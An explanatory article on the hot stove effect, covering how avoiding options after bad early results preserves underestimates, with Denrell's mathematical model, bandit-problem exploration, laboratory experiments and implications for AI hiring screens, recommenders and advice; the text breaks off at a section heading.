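# The hot stove effect: why mistaken avoidance caused by AI tends to go uncorrected

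## How avoiding an option removes the evidence about it

The hot stove effect is a bias that arises when a person, company or computer program learns about its options by trying them. A learner that wrongly believes an option is bad tries it less often or gives it up, and so misses the results that would have corrected the belief. If it wrongly believes an option is good, it keeps trying it, and poor results soon lower its estimate. Underestimates therefore tend to outlast overestimates. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses the example of restaurants, where people return to the places they like and avoid those where they had a poor experience. Someone who stops going to a good restaurant after one bad meal never learns that its food is usually good.

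Software can also avoid options, or persuade people to avoid them. When a program screens job applicants, the employer learns how well applicants do the job only if the program lets them through. An applicant rejected by mistake never gets the chance to do the job well, so the data that would be used to train the next version of the program doesn't show the mistake.

*Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) traces the term "hot stove effect" to a line in Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897). Twain warned against taking more wisdom out of an experience than it holds, and gave the example of a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid. She never sits on a hot one again, which is good, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one any more." Twain was making fun of the cat's reasoning, but even a cat that reasoned perfectly would have the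 same trouble if sitting on the lid were the only way to find out that it had cooled.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, coined the term "hot stove effect" while studying why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. They showed that a learner can end up behaving this way simply by repeating what has worked, even without the traits usually used to explain it, such as a dislike of uncertainty. The resulting bias is strongest against risky and novel options. Risky options are easy to misjudge because their results vary so much that a few bad early results are weak evidence of an option's value.

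### Four people and one option

A small example shows the arithmetic. An option is truly worth 0, because each trial pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. Four people try it once, and only those who got +1 try it again. Each person then believes that the option is worth the average of what he or she has seen. If luck divides exactly as the odds predict, the four end up like this:

| Person | First trial | Second trial | Belief |
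|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carl | −1 | none | −1 |
| Dora | −1 | none | −1 |

The mean belief is −0.25, even though the true value is 0 and everyone averaged their results correctly. If Carl and Dora had also tried twice, on average one of them would have got +1 the second time and raised their belief to 0, and the mean belief would have been 0.

Ann overestimates the option by as much as Carl and Dora underestimate it. She will keep trying it because she likes it, and further results will pull her average toward 0. Carl and Dora avoid the option, so they get no new results to correct their averages.

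Three of the six results are +1 and three are −1, so anyone who could see all of them would value the option correctly. The average of the four people's beliefs is biased because it gives the two unlucky people's opinions, which each rest on a single trial, the same weight as Ann's and Ben's better-informed ones.

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, warns against attributing pessimism like that of the four people to temperament, as an observer who knew only their views might do. A firm may underrate a university's graduates because its first few hires from there went badly and it recruited fewer afterwards, even if it has no prejudice against them.

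### Avoidance errors and pursuit errors

Carl and Dora are making an avoidance error, which means passing over an option because one judges it worse than it is. Ann's second trial was a pursuit error, which means taking an option because one judges it better than it is. Neither mistake changes the average result here, since the option is worth 0. If the odds of a +1 were 60% instead of 50%, the option would be worth 0.2 a round, and Carl and Dora would miss out on that average gain without noticing.

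People who mistakenly avoid an option would not notice the loss because it is a foregone outcome, the result the option would have produced if someone had taken it. An avoidance error leaves nothing to look at, unlike a pursuit error, which produces a bad hire or a failed product that somebody has to deal with.

Many fields call these mistakes "false negatives" or "false positives", depending on what a test is meant to detect. Turning away a good candidate is a false negative if a hiring test is meant to detect good candidates, while blocking an honest customer's payment is a false positive because a fraud detector is meant to detect fraud. The term "avoidance error" covers both, because in each case somebody refused an option that was better than it looked, and the refusal hid the evidence.

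Making a learner less likely to avoid good options tends to make it more likely to keep bad ones. Denrell and March found that learners are more willing to take up risky and new activities when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember past results less reliably. These traits also make them hold on to options that are poor in both the short and long run, because a learner that keeps trying options after a bad start will keep trying bad options too.

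### Bandit problems, greedy rules and exploration

Mathematicians and computer scientists study this situation as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option it chose. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) tested a simple version in which 42 students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons on a screen. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2 points. The students did not know these odds. They made 400 choices, and after each one they saw only the result of the button they had clicked.

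The simplest way to play is the greedy rule, which always chooses the option that currently looks best. Suppose a greedy player tries both buttons once and then compares their averages before each press. The safe button's average stays at 3. A zero on any of the first three presses of the better button pulls its average below 3 (to 0, 2 or about 2.67), and the player never presses it again. The chance of at least one zero in three presses is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so nearly half of all greedy players would permanently give up the better button within three presses.

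The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. A player who occasionally returned to the abandoned button would eventually see its average rise toward 3.2 points. But if that button really gave only 2 points on average, each return would earn the player about a point less than the other button would, and the player cannot tell beforehand which is true.

Fujikawa's students were not strictly greedy, and they pressed the better button 48% of the time. Two of the 42 never pressed it. Three pressed it exactly once in 400 choices, as a greedy player would after a first press that paid nothing. Researchers still dispute how strong the hot stove effect is in people, because another habit has the opposite effect in this game. People rely on small samples of past results, and a small sample often contains no zeros, which makes the risky button look better than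 it is. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Greg Barron and Ido Erev found that people chose the better button 63% of the time, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weaker than the effect of small samples. Fujikawa concluded from his lower figure that the two were about equally important.

### Two ways AI can cause avoidance

An AI system can itself be the learner. It tries an option, gets poor early results and drops it, much as Carl and Dora did. A program that allocates interviews or picks the next experiment can make this mistake.

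Some AI systems repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small language models working as agents, which carry out a task by calling software tools while a surrounding program adds each call and its result to a running transcript. On at least 90% of the test items, a recorded failure made the model more likely to make the same call again. When the models wrote their most probable continuation, they reproduced the failed call word for word on 19% of items, against 0% before the failure. By the paper's estimate, 83% of this effect comes from the surface form of the failed call, which is now in the transcript, and very little comes from misunderstanding the error. These are immediate repetitions within one task rather than choices among options over many rounds. Even so, before blaming the hot stove effect for a system's mistakes, there is reason to check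 whether the system avoids what has gone badly.

The other way is through advice, when the system tells a user to avoid an option and the user, who has never tried it, does so. Such advice is often useful. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which accurate advice significantly improved how people learned from rewards, and notes that inaccurate instruction often did harm.

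In *Attitude learning through exploration*, Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007) tested how bad advice affects later learning. The advice came in notes supposedly written by an earlier player, where a study today might use a chatbot. Ninety students played a computer game in which good beans added energy and bad beans took it away, and they could only learn what a bean did by eating it. Half of the students got a note saying that most beans were bad and advising them not to eat when in doubt. The other half got the opposite advice. Both notes were wrong, since good and bad beans were equally common.

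Over the whole group, the notes made little reliable difference, but they mattered for the students who followed them closely. Those who heeded the warning were worse at recognizing good beans than bad ones, and they assumed that unfamiliar beans were bad too. Those who followed the encouragement to eat showed neither bias. The more closely students followed the warning, the better they thought their own strategy was, but this did not hold for the encouragement. Students chose how closely to follow the notes, so a cautious temperament may explain part of the pattern. The evidence linking eating few beans to learning little about good ones is stronger than the evidence for the note's effect.

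### Why the source of the belief does not matter

Carl had one bad result and a student with a discouraging note had none, yet both can get stuck avoiding an option. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the effect. The learner must get information about an option only by choosing it, and the choice must depend on how good the learner expects that option to be compared with the alternatives. Neither assumption restricts where the expectation comes from, so the source could be a bad first try, a rumor, a prejudice or a sentence from an AI assistant.

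Suppose an assistant overrates five restaurants and underrates five others. A user who follows its advice eats at the overrated ones and discovers the mistakes, but skips the underrated ones and never learns that they are better than the assistant said. Any complaints that reach the developer will therefore be about overrated restaurants. Correcting those errors leaves only the underratings, even though the assistant originally made equal numbers of both mistakes.

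Le Mens and colleagues show that the bias disappears when the chance of trying an option does not depend on the learner's estimate of it, because the estimates are then correct on average. Avoidance can preserve a false belief, but something else has to create it. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* points out that avoiding coffee shops can delay an anxious patient's discovery that a fear of them is unfounded, but cannot make the fear grow.

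Even when both assumptions hold, the belief does not always last, because people sometimes explore enough on their own to correct it. Vanlooy and colleagues gave participants a false preference between two bags of colored balls with identical contents by showing them twelve draws from one bag and only four from the other. Participants then drew from whichever bag they liked. The false preference showed signs of lasting when a draw could bring a loss, but not when it could bring only a gain or nothing.

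### Four questions to ask of any case

How long an avoidance error lasts, and how much harm it does, depends on the setting. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

- Is the avoidance total or partial? A firm that still hires a few people from the university it distrusts gets some evidence, and its estimate can recover slowly. Denrell proves that smaller samples are enough to produce the bias, even without complete avoidance, but also that it fades as trials accumulate. A firm that hires nobody from there has nothing to accumulate.

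- Does anyone else still sample the option? *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of Denrell's research, observes that friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise have avoided. It matters whom the exposure reaches. In data from a chain of more than 4,500 hotels, Le Mens and colleagues found that a hotel's popularity mainly raised the chance of a return visit among guests who had been dissatisfied, the very people whose low opinion needed another test. Popularity that mainly brought back satisfied guests could push average opinion down instead. Outside help also runs short when everybody consults one common rating: Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect, in which a low rating keeps away the very customers whose reviews might raise it.

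- Can the choice be reversed? A diner can go back to a restaurant next month. A rejected applicant may have taken another job by the time the employer thinks again, and a patient whose doctors stopped treatment may have died.

- Who would pay for another trial? The person who bears the cost is often not the one who gains from the answer. A manager who interviews a candidate with a low score gives up an afternoon, while most of the benefit goes to later applicants with similar scores and to whoever hires them. When nobody has a reason of their own to pay, a mistake that one cheap trial would expose can stand for years.

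## The mathematical model and what it proves

Carl and Dora in the earlier example gave up after one bad result and never came back. Most learners instead move away from an option gradually, return to it now and then, or keep using it on a smaller scale. The bias still occurs in these milder cases, and a mathematical model gives its size and the conditions under which it disappears.

### Caution from two simple rules

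A model can reproduce the caution that Denrell and March described without any built-in dislike of risk. It needs only a learning rule, which determines how a new result changes the learner's opinion of an option, and a choice rule, which determines how opinions affect what the learner tries next.

Suppose that each round a learner chooses between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Her estimate of the risky option's payoff starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each result she gets from it. Nine times out of ten she takes whichever option looks better, and the tenth time she takes the other one.

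Her opinion always lies between −1 and +1, so moving it halfway toward a result gives it the same sign as that result. She likes the risky option after a +1 and dislikes it after a −1. While she likes it, she has a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) each round of trying it and getting a −1. While she dislikes it, she has a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) each round of trying it and getting a +1. Bad opinions therefore last nine times as long as good ones on average. In the long run she dislikes the risky option in 90% of rounds and takes it in only 18%, although it is worth as much as the safe one.

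The same calculation works when the risky option is slightly better or worse than the safe one, and when the learner is less consistent. The table gives the long-run share of rounds in which she takes the risky option.

| Chance that the risky option pays +1 | Takes the worse-looking option 10% of the time | Takes the worse-looking option 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (worse than the safe option) | 16% | 39% |
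| 50% (equally good) | 18% | 42% |
| 60% (better) | 21% | 46% |

A consistent learner takes the risky option in only 21% of rounds even when it is the better of the two. The inconsistent learner takes it more than twice as often, which illustrates Denrell and March's finding that imprecise learning protects against avoidance errors. But when the risky option is the worse one, the inconsistent learner loses about 0.08 a round, compared with 0.03 for the consistent learner.

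New options are at a disadvantage for a related reason. Many give poor results at first because nobody has practiced using them, and a learner who judges a new tool by her first clumsy attempts may drop it before practice improves her results. Denrell and March also found that the bias can arise without anyone learning. When competition removes firms that do badly and others copy the ones that do well, a practice with variable results can vanish from an industry after some bad luck, even if no manager ever changed her mind about it.

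### When luck favors the risky option

In 1996, James March had found in simulations that this kind of learning could make people seek risk as well as avoid it. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell developed a formal theory of when each happens. In his model, a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average payoff, may still learn to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same average if the uncertain option's payoffs are symmetric around that average. This can happen even if she follows the best possible learning policy.

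Risk seeking can arise when the uncertain option is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally pays far less. For example, an option that pays +1 with 90% probability and −9 with 10% probability has an average of 0. After five trials, 59% of people (0.9⁵) have seen only gains and think the option is better than a sure 0. Those who keep choosing it will eventually see a loss, but most people overrate it at first.

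An option with rare large gains has the opposite problem. In another of his games, Fujikawa gave students a choice between a button that paid 32 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, and one that always paid 3 points. The first button was worth 3.2 points on average, but students pressed it only 22% of the time. In the first five presses, 59% of players would see no payoff. Fujikawa attributes the low figure partly to the hot stove effect and partly to people's reliance on small samples, both of which lead players to avoid the button in this game.

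### When a bad start only shrinks the next sample

Denrell proved that smaller samples are enough to produce the bias. The proof covers cases such as an animal that searches for one kind of plant but still comes across some of another kind.

His model has two periods. In the first, the learner tries an option k times and takes the average of the results. If that average is above some cut-off c, she tries the option h more times ("h" for high). Otherwise she tries it l more times ("l" for low). Then she averages everything she has seen. The payoffs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Since the true mean is 0, any departure of her expected final average from 0 is bias:

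**Bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)**

Denrell's main example starts with two trials, followed by ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an expected final average of −0.141.

The figure of −0.141 can be calculated by hand. After two trials, half of all learners have a positive average, with a mean of 0.564. They then take ten more trials, whose expected average is 0. Since the first two trials are only two of their twelve results, their average shrinks to a sixth of its size, or 0.094. The other half start at −0.564 on average but take only one more trial, so the first two trials make up two-thirds of their results and their average ends at −0.376. The midpoint between 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141.

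A bad start simply counts for more in a short record than a good start counts for in a long one.

Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative in this example, and 58.3% when the standard deviation is 5. An exact calculation gives 58.5% in both cases, because multiplying every payoff by five does not change any signs. More than half of the final averages are negative because about 37% of the learners who began with a positive average end with a negative one, while only about 20% of those who began with a negative average end with a positive one.

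### What makes the bias larger or smaller

More variable payoffs make the bias worse. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected average in the example falls to −0.705, five times as far below zero. First impressions are then further from the truth, whether too high or too low. The long second sample still corrects most of the error in the high ones, but the short one corrects little of the error in the low ones.

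The bias also depends on the cut-off, c. It is greatest when c equals the option's true value, because who takes the large sample then depends on luck. Raising the cut-off in the example from 0 to 1 shrinks the bias to −0.052, since most learners fall below it and take the small sample. A cut-off of −1 gives the same figure, because most learners then take the large one. Options close to the standard for keeping them are therefore the most likely to be judged unfairly.

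A longer first look also helps. With ten first trials in place of two, and everything else unchanged, the bias is again about −0.052.

The effect of later samples depends on who takes them. These figures come from the same formula, with two first trials, a cut-off of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Trials after a good start | Trials after a bad start | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.235 |
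| 10 | 1 | −0.141 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.034 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.188 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.005 |

One further trial after a bad start removes 40% of the bias that complete avoidance would cause, and five remove most of it. More samples reduce the bias because averages eventually approach the true value, but only if the people who had a bad start get them. When only the lucky learners go from ten further trials to 1,000, the bias grows from −0.141 to −0.188, because their overestimates disappear and no longer offset the others' underestimates. A company could therefore collect an enormous amount of data about an option and still have a workforce that underrates it.

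None of this depends on the bell curve or on a sharp cut-off. Denrell proves that the expected final average lies below the true mean for any payoff distribution, as long as the learner always takes at least one more trial and takes more of them the better the first average was. The proof comes down to one identity, in which n is the number of second-period trials:

**Expected final average = true mean + k × Cov(first average, 1 / (k + n))**

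"Cov" stands for covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If a better first average leads to more trials, 1/(k + n) falls as the first average rises, so the covariance is negative. The paper's printed proof leaves out the factor k, which changes the size of the bias but not its direction. For payoffs that are symmetric around a single peak, Denrell also proves that most learners' estimates, not only the average estimate, end below the true value.

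The result also holds for learners who give extra weight to recent outcomes. If each new outcome replaces 20% of the old opinion, a first impression keeps 80% of its weight after one more trial and about 11% after ten.

### Learners who allow for small samples

One might object that Carl and Dora were naive and should have known that one trial proves little. A Bayesian learner does know this. She starts from a prior, a description of how good such options usually are, and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies, so a small sample moves her less than a large one.

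The first part of Denrell's result is that such learners' beliefs are right on average. Across all learners and all the options they might meet, the mean belief equals the mean of the prior, no matter how the first impression affects the size of the second sample. If a learner could predict that her next trials would raise her opinion on average, she should have raised it already. Her expected opinion therefore stays the same even if she chooses to take fewer trials.

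Yet most of these learners end up below the prior mean if a good first impression leads to a larger sample. Denrell proves this for the case in which both payoffs and the true values of options follow bell curves. In his example the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and learners again take two trials followed by ten or one. When luck in a single trial also has a standard deviation of 1, 53.4% of learners end with a negative belief. With much noisier payoffs the figure is 57.7%. (Denrell gives the noise in the second case as a variance of 5, but his figure matches a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 would give 55.9%.)

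Most beliefs can be negative while the average is 0 because the optimists hold stronger views. They have taken twelve trials and can justify moving well away from the prior, while most of the pessimists have taken three and stay close to it. In the noisier case, 42.3% hold positive beliefs and 57.7% hold negative ones, so the positive beliefs must be, on average, about 1.36 times as far from 0 as the negative ones.

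So it matters how an organization collects its members' opinions. If each of these learners reported how good she thought her option was, the average report would be accurate. But if they voted on whether their options were better or worse than usual, the majority would say worse, although they all know that only half of such options are worse than usual. Their caution about small samples limits the size of each learner's error, but it does not make up for the trials that the pessimists skipped.

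Estimates that are right on average can also be far off for a particular option. A learner whose prior centers on 0 will underrate an exceptionally good option until she has tried it many times, whatever her sampling policy. In Denrell's illustration, the options' values and the noise both have a variance of 1, and an option truly worth 5 gets an expected estimate of 2.5 after one trial.

### Why giving up can be the right decision

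The main objection to treating a lasting underestimate as a fault, as the discussion so far has done, is that it may result from a sensible search. Trials take resources, and a learner who insisted on never wrongly rejecting a good option would waste too many of them on bad ones. Michael Rothschild made this argument in 1974 about a shop experimenting with prices, and Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended it to a wider class of bandit problems in 2000. Economists call the outcome incomplete learning, meaning that the learner rightly stops before discovering which option is best.

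In an example simple enough to solve exactly, an option is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pays +1 in 60% of rounds and −1 in the rest, and a bad one does the reverse, so they average 0.2 and −0.2 a round. The alternative always pays 0. The learner knows all of this except which kind of option she has, and she values a payoff in any round at 99% of the same payoff one round earlier.

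Her best policy is to keep trying until the −1s outnumber the +1s by six, and then quit for good. This earns her an expected 6.95 points, discounted to the first round. She will eventually quit every bad option, but she will also quit about 9% of the good ones after a run of bad luck, and nothing will correct that mistake. So even under the best policy, all lasting errors are avoidance errors.

If she waited until the −1s led by seven, she would abandon only 6% of those good options. But her expected total would fall to 6.85, because she would lose more in the extra rounds on bad options than she would gain by keeping more of the good ones.

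McLennan and a co-author (2012) studied decision makers who choose from a continuous range of actions, one of which reveals nothing. They gave conditions under which a learner's beliefs may settle at a point where she chooses that action and so never learns the truth. This can be optimal even if she looks ahead and values experimentation. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a choice between two options. In suitable conditions, a rational learner keeps a mistakenly low opinion of the better option and overestimates the chance of its bad outcome.

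In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic errors of judgment can arise even when people process their information perfectly and know how their own choices shaped it. These errors can arise when search is "interested", meaning that the searcher has a stake in what each trial yields. For example, someone eating dinner wants a good meal as well as information about the restaurant. A critic whose newspaper pays the bill is closer to disinterested search and has less reason to stay away after a poor first visit.

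Even a foresighted learner with an optimal strategy develops a bias against options that take practice. In *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compared options whose payoffs start low and rise with practice to options whose payoffs start high and fall, with the same expected value overall. The learner comes to prefer the ones that start high. In an essay for Warwick Business School, Denrell writes that entrepreneurs with an irrational faith in their product are more likely to discover when persistence is worthwhile, but the cost is so high that he calls the competency trap one "no firm should try to avoid".

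### How much abandonment the argument excuses

The objection is right that a lasting avoidance error doesn't always come from a bad decision, but it is a much weaker defense of a greedy learner. In the example of the good and bad options, a greedy learner tries the option only when it looks at least as good as the alternative, so she quits the first time the −1s outnumber the +1s by one. She abandons two-thirds of the good options instead of 9%, and her expected total is 3.19 points instead of 6.95. After a single −1, the option looks worse than the alternative by 0.04 points a round, so quitting is the best choice for that round. Her mistake is to ignore the later rounds, when she could use what she learned from trying the option again to make a better decision.

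How early a learner should quit depends on how much future payoffs count. If each round's payoff is worth 90% of the previous one's, the best policy is to quit when the −1s lead by two, and a learner who follows it will abandon 44% of good options.

Impatience also changes which exploration rules are worth recommending. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, compared six rules for learners who discount future rewards. They included an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which ranks options by estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option at random from the learner's current beliefs and picks the highest. Both usually do well in research on bandit problems, which commonly measures performance by regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best option. With discounting, though, they can do badly compared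 with rules built directly on the trade-off between earning now and learning for later. The optimal strategy for a learner who discounts sometimes settles on an inferior option forever, so its expected regret grows without limit. It is still optimal because losses in the distant future hardly matter to that learner.

So anyone defending early quitting has to justify a discount rate, and the right rate depends on whose future is at stake. A person about to leave a job has little use for what a trial would teach her, but her employer may use the answer for years. The case for another trial is even stronger when many people rely on the same record.

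The proof of optimality also assumes that the learner starts with sound beliefs. Suppose someone convinces her that the option has only an 8% chance of being good, when the true chance is 50%. That belief is as discouraging as having already seen six more −1s than +1s, so if she follows the same policy, she never tries the option. She gives up an expected 6.95 points, even though her calculations are correct. The theory of rational abandonment justifies quitting in response to evidence, so it doesn't justify avoiding an option because of a false belief that she took from someone else and never tested.

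### When the asymmetry weakens or reverses

In Denrell's identity, the bias comes entirely from the link between the first impression and the number of later trials, so anything that breaks this link removes the bias.

One way is to let people see foregone outcomes. If the learner in the first example could see the risky option's result in every round, even when she hadn't chosen it, a bad opinion would last no longer than a good one. She would take the risky option in 50% of rounds instead of 18%. If it paid +1 with 60% probability, she would take it in 58% of rounds instead of 21%. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* likewise implies that information about foregone payoffs increases risk taking, and Denrell notes that this matches experimental results.

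Fujikawa lists two other designs that control the effect in experiments: free sampling, in which people can look at results before any of their choices count, and forced sampling, in which the experimenter makes them try each option. Outside the laboratory, compulsory contact also controls the effect when it applies equally to people with good and bad impressions. Even limited contact can help. In the table of later samples above, guaranteeing five further trials after a bad start would cut the bias from −0.141 to −0.034.

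The bias reverses if poor impressions lead to more trials than good ones. Suppose a buyer tests two parts from each new supplier. If they disappoint, she tests ten more, and if they look fine, she tests only one more before signing the contract. Her numbers are those of Denrell's example with the two sample sizes exchanged, so the expected error is +0.141 and 58.5% of suppliers who are exactly average are rated above average. The ten extra tests clear most suppliers who were merely unlucky, but those who were merely lucky get a contract after only three tests. If she keeps buying from them, she will eventually discover the mistake, since every delivery is another trial.

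## People who stop trying: laboratory games and retail managers

If the bias arises because people try disappointing options less often, it should disappear when they can also see the outcomes of the options they turned down. Psychologists have tested this by showing some volunteers every outcome and others only the outcomes of their own choices, in experiments with edible beans, strangers on video and beehives. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the evidence from hiring relies instead on luck in managers' early hires.

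### The bean game

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) introduced the game that the students with the misleading notes later played. Beans appear one at a time. Eating a good one adds 10 points of energy, eating a bad one takes away 10, and every turn uses up 1 point. In the first experiment, 88 students at Indiana University saw each of 36 beans three times, then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

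Each bean always had the same effect, so a single taste was reliable evidence, unlike a single trial in the mathematical model. But similar beans were hard to tell apart. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and no simple rule such as "avoid speckled beans" worked. A student who had eaten a bad bean might therefore avoid a good one that looked similar.

The students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had seen but only 61% of the good ones. Over the three rounds they learned to eat far fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

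A second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether people remember bad beans better because losses make a stronger impression than gains. Half the students saw a bean's effect only if they accepted it, while the other half also saw what each rejected bean would have done. Everyone had five seconds to study the result. If memory were the cause, both groups should have learned the bad beans better. The students who saw only the effects of beans they accepted learned the bad ones much better, but those who saw every effect learned good and bad beans equally well. The results were the same whether the instructions described the game as gaining points or as avoiding losses.

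Students who saw everything judged the beans about as accurately overall as the other group, but their mistakes did not lean toward rejecting good beans. Measuring only overall accuracy would therefore have missed the other group's bias.

Two further experiments changed how willing students were to take a bean. In the first, 130 students solved paper mazes between rounds. Some guided an animal to food and played for gains, while others helped an animal escape a predator and played to avoid losses. The food-maze group accepted 69% of beans, compared with 56% for the predator-maze group, and showed a smaller gap between what they learned about bad beans and good ones. The mazes made no further difference once the researchers controlled for how many beans each student had accepted.

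In the other experiment, 137 students played with gains and losses of different sizes. They accepted 73% of beans when good ones added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, but 63% when good ones added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. The gap in learning was again smaller when students accepted more beans. Memory could also explain this result, because people may remember large gains and losses better than small ones. The experiment that revealed the effects of rejected beans is therefore stronger evidence.

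The game also rules out prior prejudice as an explanation, because the beans were imaginary and students had no earlier opinion of them. But even students who saw every outcome showed another bias, tending to call an unfamiliar bean bad when it was equally similar to known good and bad ones. So people do give bad experiences extra weight when they judge something new by its resemblance to something familiar. An employer who learned the truth about one university's graduates might still be too wary of graduates from a similar university.

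### Strangers on video

People do have opinions about strangers before they meet them. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether one-sided feedback keeps those opinions too low. Their volunteers watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, the experiment had 120 participants and 56 videos. For each decision, the participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over, in which case it could become €30 that the stranger would either share or keep.

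An equal share was €15, so trusting strangers paid off on average if more than half of them shared, and 80% did. Trusting everyone would have earned an average of €12 per decision, compared with €7.50 for trusting no one. But participants expected only 52% of the strangers to share. At that rate, trusting would earn an average of €7.80, barely more than keeping the money.

Some participants never found out what the strangers had decided, some found out only about those they had trusted, and some found out about everyone. Those who saw everyone's decisions raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. People in the other two groups didn't notice that their skepticism was unjustified.

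The original paper reports that seeing everyone's decisions reduced cynicism, but Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that the bias vanished. Dean's figures fit the original paper's claim better, because 71% is still 9 points below the true share, although most of the initial 28-point gap closed.

Surprisingly, people benefited little from learning only about the strangers they had trusted. Someone who trusts half the strangers and finds that most of those share has good evidence that people are more honest than she thought, but she may instead credit her skill at reading faces. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, point to another possible explanation. Some experiments suggest that people who get no feedback remember what they expected as though it had happened. A participant who refused to trust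 a stranger would then remember that stranger as a cheat, so avoidance could strengthen a false belief as well as preserve it.

Participants in the trust experiment were already too cynical when it began, so it does not rule out prior prejudice. The experiment helps explain why such cynicism lasts, but not where it came from. This cynicism is widespread. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and in every one the managers underestimated other people's trustworthiness by at least 15%.

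### Relying on a single clue

A learning trap is a lasting mistake caused by how people learn from experience. The hot stove effect is one example. Rich and Gureckis showed that people can fall into it even without bad luck, because they tend to simplify.

In one experiment, 101 people recruited online played beekeepers. The bees had two or six legs, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or no antennae, which made 16 varieties. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two of these features. Players earned 2 cents for harvesting honey from a friendly hive and lost 10 cents if they were stung. They saw every variety four times.

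Suppose the dangerous bees are those with stripes and six legs. A player gets stung and decides that all striped bees are dangerous. She then avoids eight varieties, four of which are friendly. She is never stung again, so her rule seems to work perfectly, but she earns only 16 cents from each set of 16 hives when she could earn 24. She could discover the mistake only by visiting striped bees with two legs, which she now avoids.

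Some players learned about a hive only if they harvested from it, while others also learned what would have happened at the hives they avoided.

| Result | Saw only harvested hives | Saw every hive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in a final test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fit a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share: 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| Players who identified the two relevant features | 22.9% | 40.4% |

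The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are borderline. Someone who followed the true rule would score 75% in the second row, because the true rule and a one-feature rule agree on 12 of the 16 varieties. Players who saw only their own harvests scored higher, which suggests that many had settled on one feature. Players who saw every hive did not reliably earn more in the test, partly because a few of them harvested almost everywhere and lost earnings to stings.

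The players who fell into the trap were willing to explore at the start. In the first 16 turns, those who could learn only by harvesting visited more hives than the others did, but many settled on a rule before they had found the right one.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated a similar task with an established computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it saw only the outcomes of its own choices, but avoided it when given the same number of outcomes selected at random. Its choices, rather than a shortage of information, had kept it from seeing the cases that would have corrected it. The model also avoided the trap when they switched off its tendency to concentrate on particular features, although it then took longer to learn to avoid the bad options.

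The simpler form of the hot stove effect, in which people avoid a single unpredictable option after bad luck with it, has been harder to produce in the laboratory. Rich and Gureckis call it surprisingly difficult, and the dispute over Fujikawa's button experiment is consistent with their assessment.

### When people see everything and still choose badly

Showing people what the option they rejected would have paid does not correct every reason for avoiding a good option. Erev's *Recommender Systems and Learning Traps* describes 128 people who made 100 choices between a button that always paid 0 and a risky one. After each choice, they saw what both buttons had paid. When the risky button had a 10% chance of paying +10 and otherwise paid −1, it was worth 0.1 on average, but people chose it only 27% of the time. When it had a 10% chance of paying −10 and otherwise paid +1, it was worth −0.1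 on average, and people chose it 58% of the time.

The hot stove effect cannot explain these choices, because people saw each button's results even when they did not press it. They gave too little weight to rare events. A company's managers may therefore still misjudge a risky option after seeing its full record, especially if most of its benefit comes from an occasional large success.

Erev draws a lesson for recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. After two bad experiences with a product category, a person may stop exploring it and remember it as unattractive. A program that learns from people's choices could treat this avoidance as a settled taste and stop suggesting the category. Erev argues that giving users what they say they want may not be enough, and that designers should sometimes encourage them to explore.

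### Early luck at a large retailer

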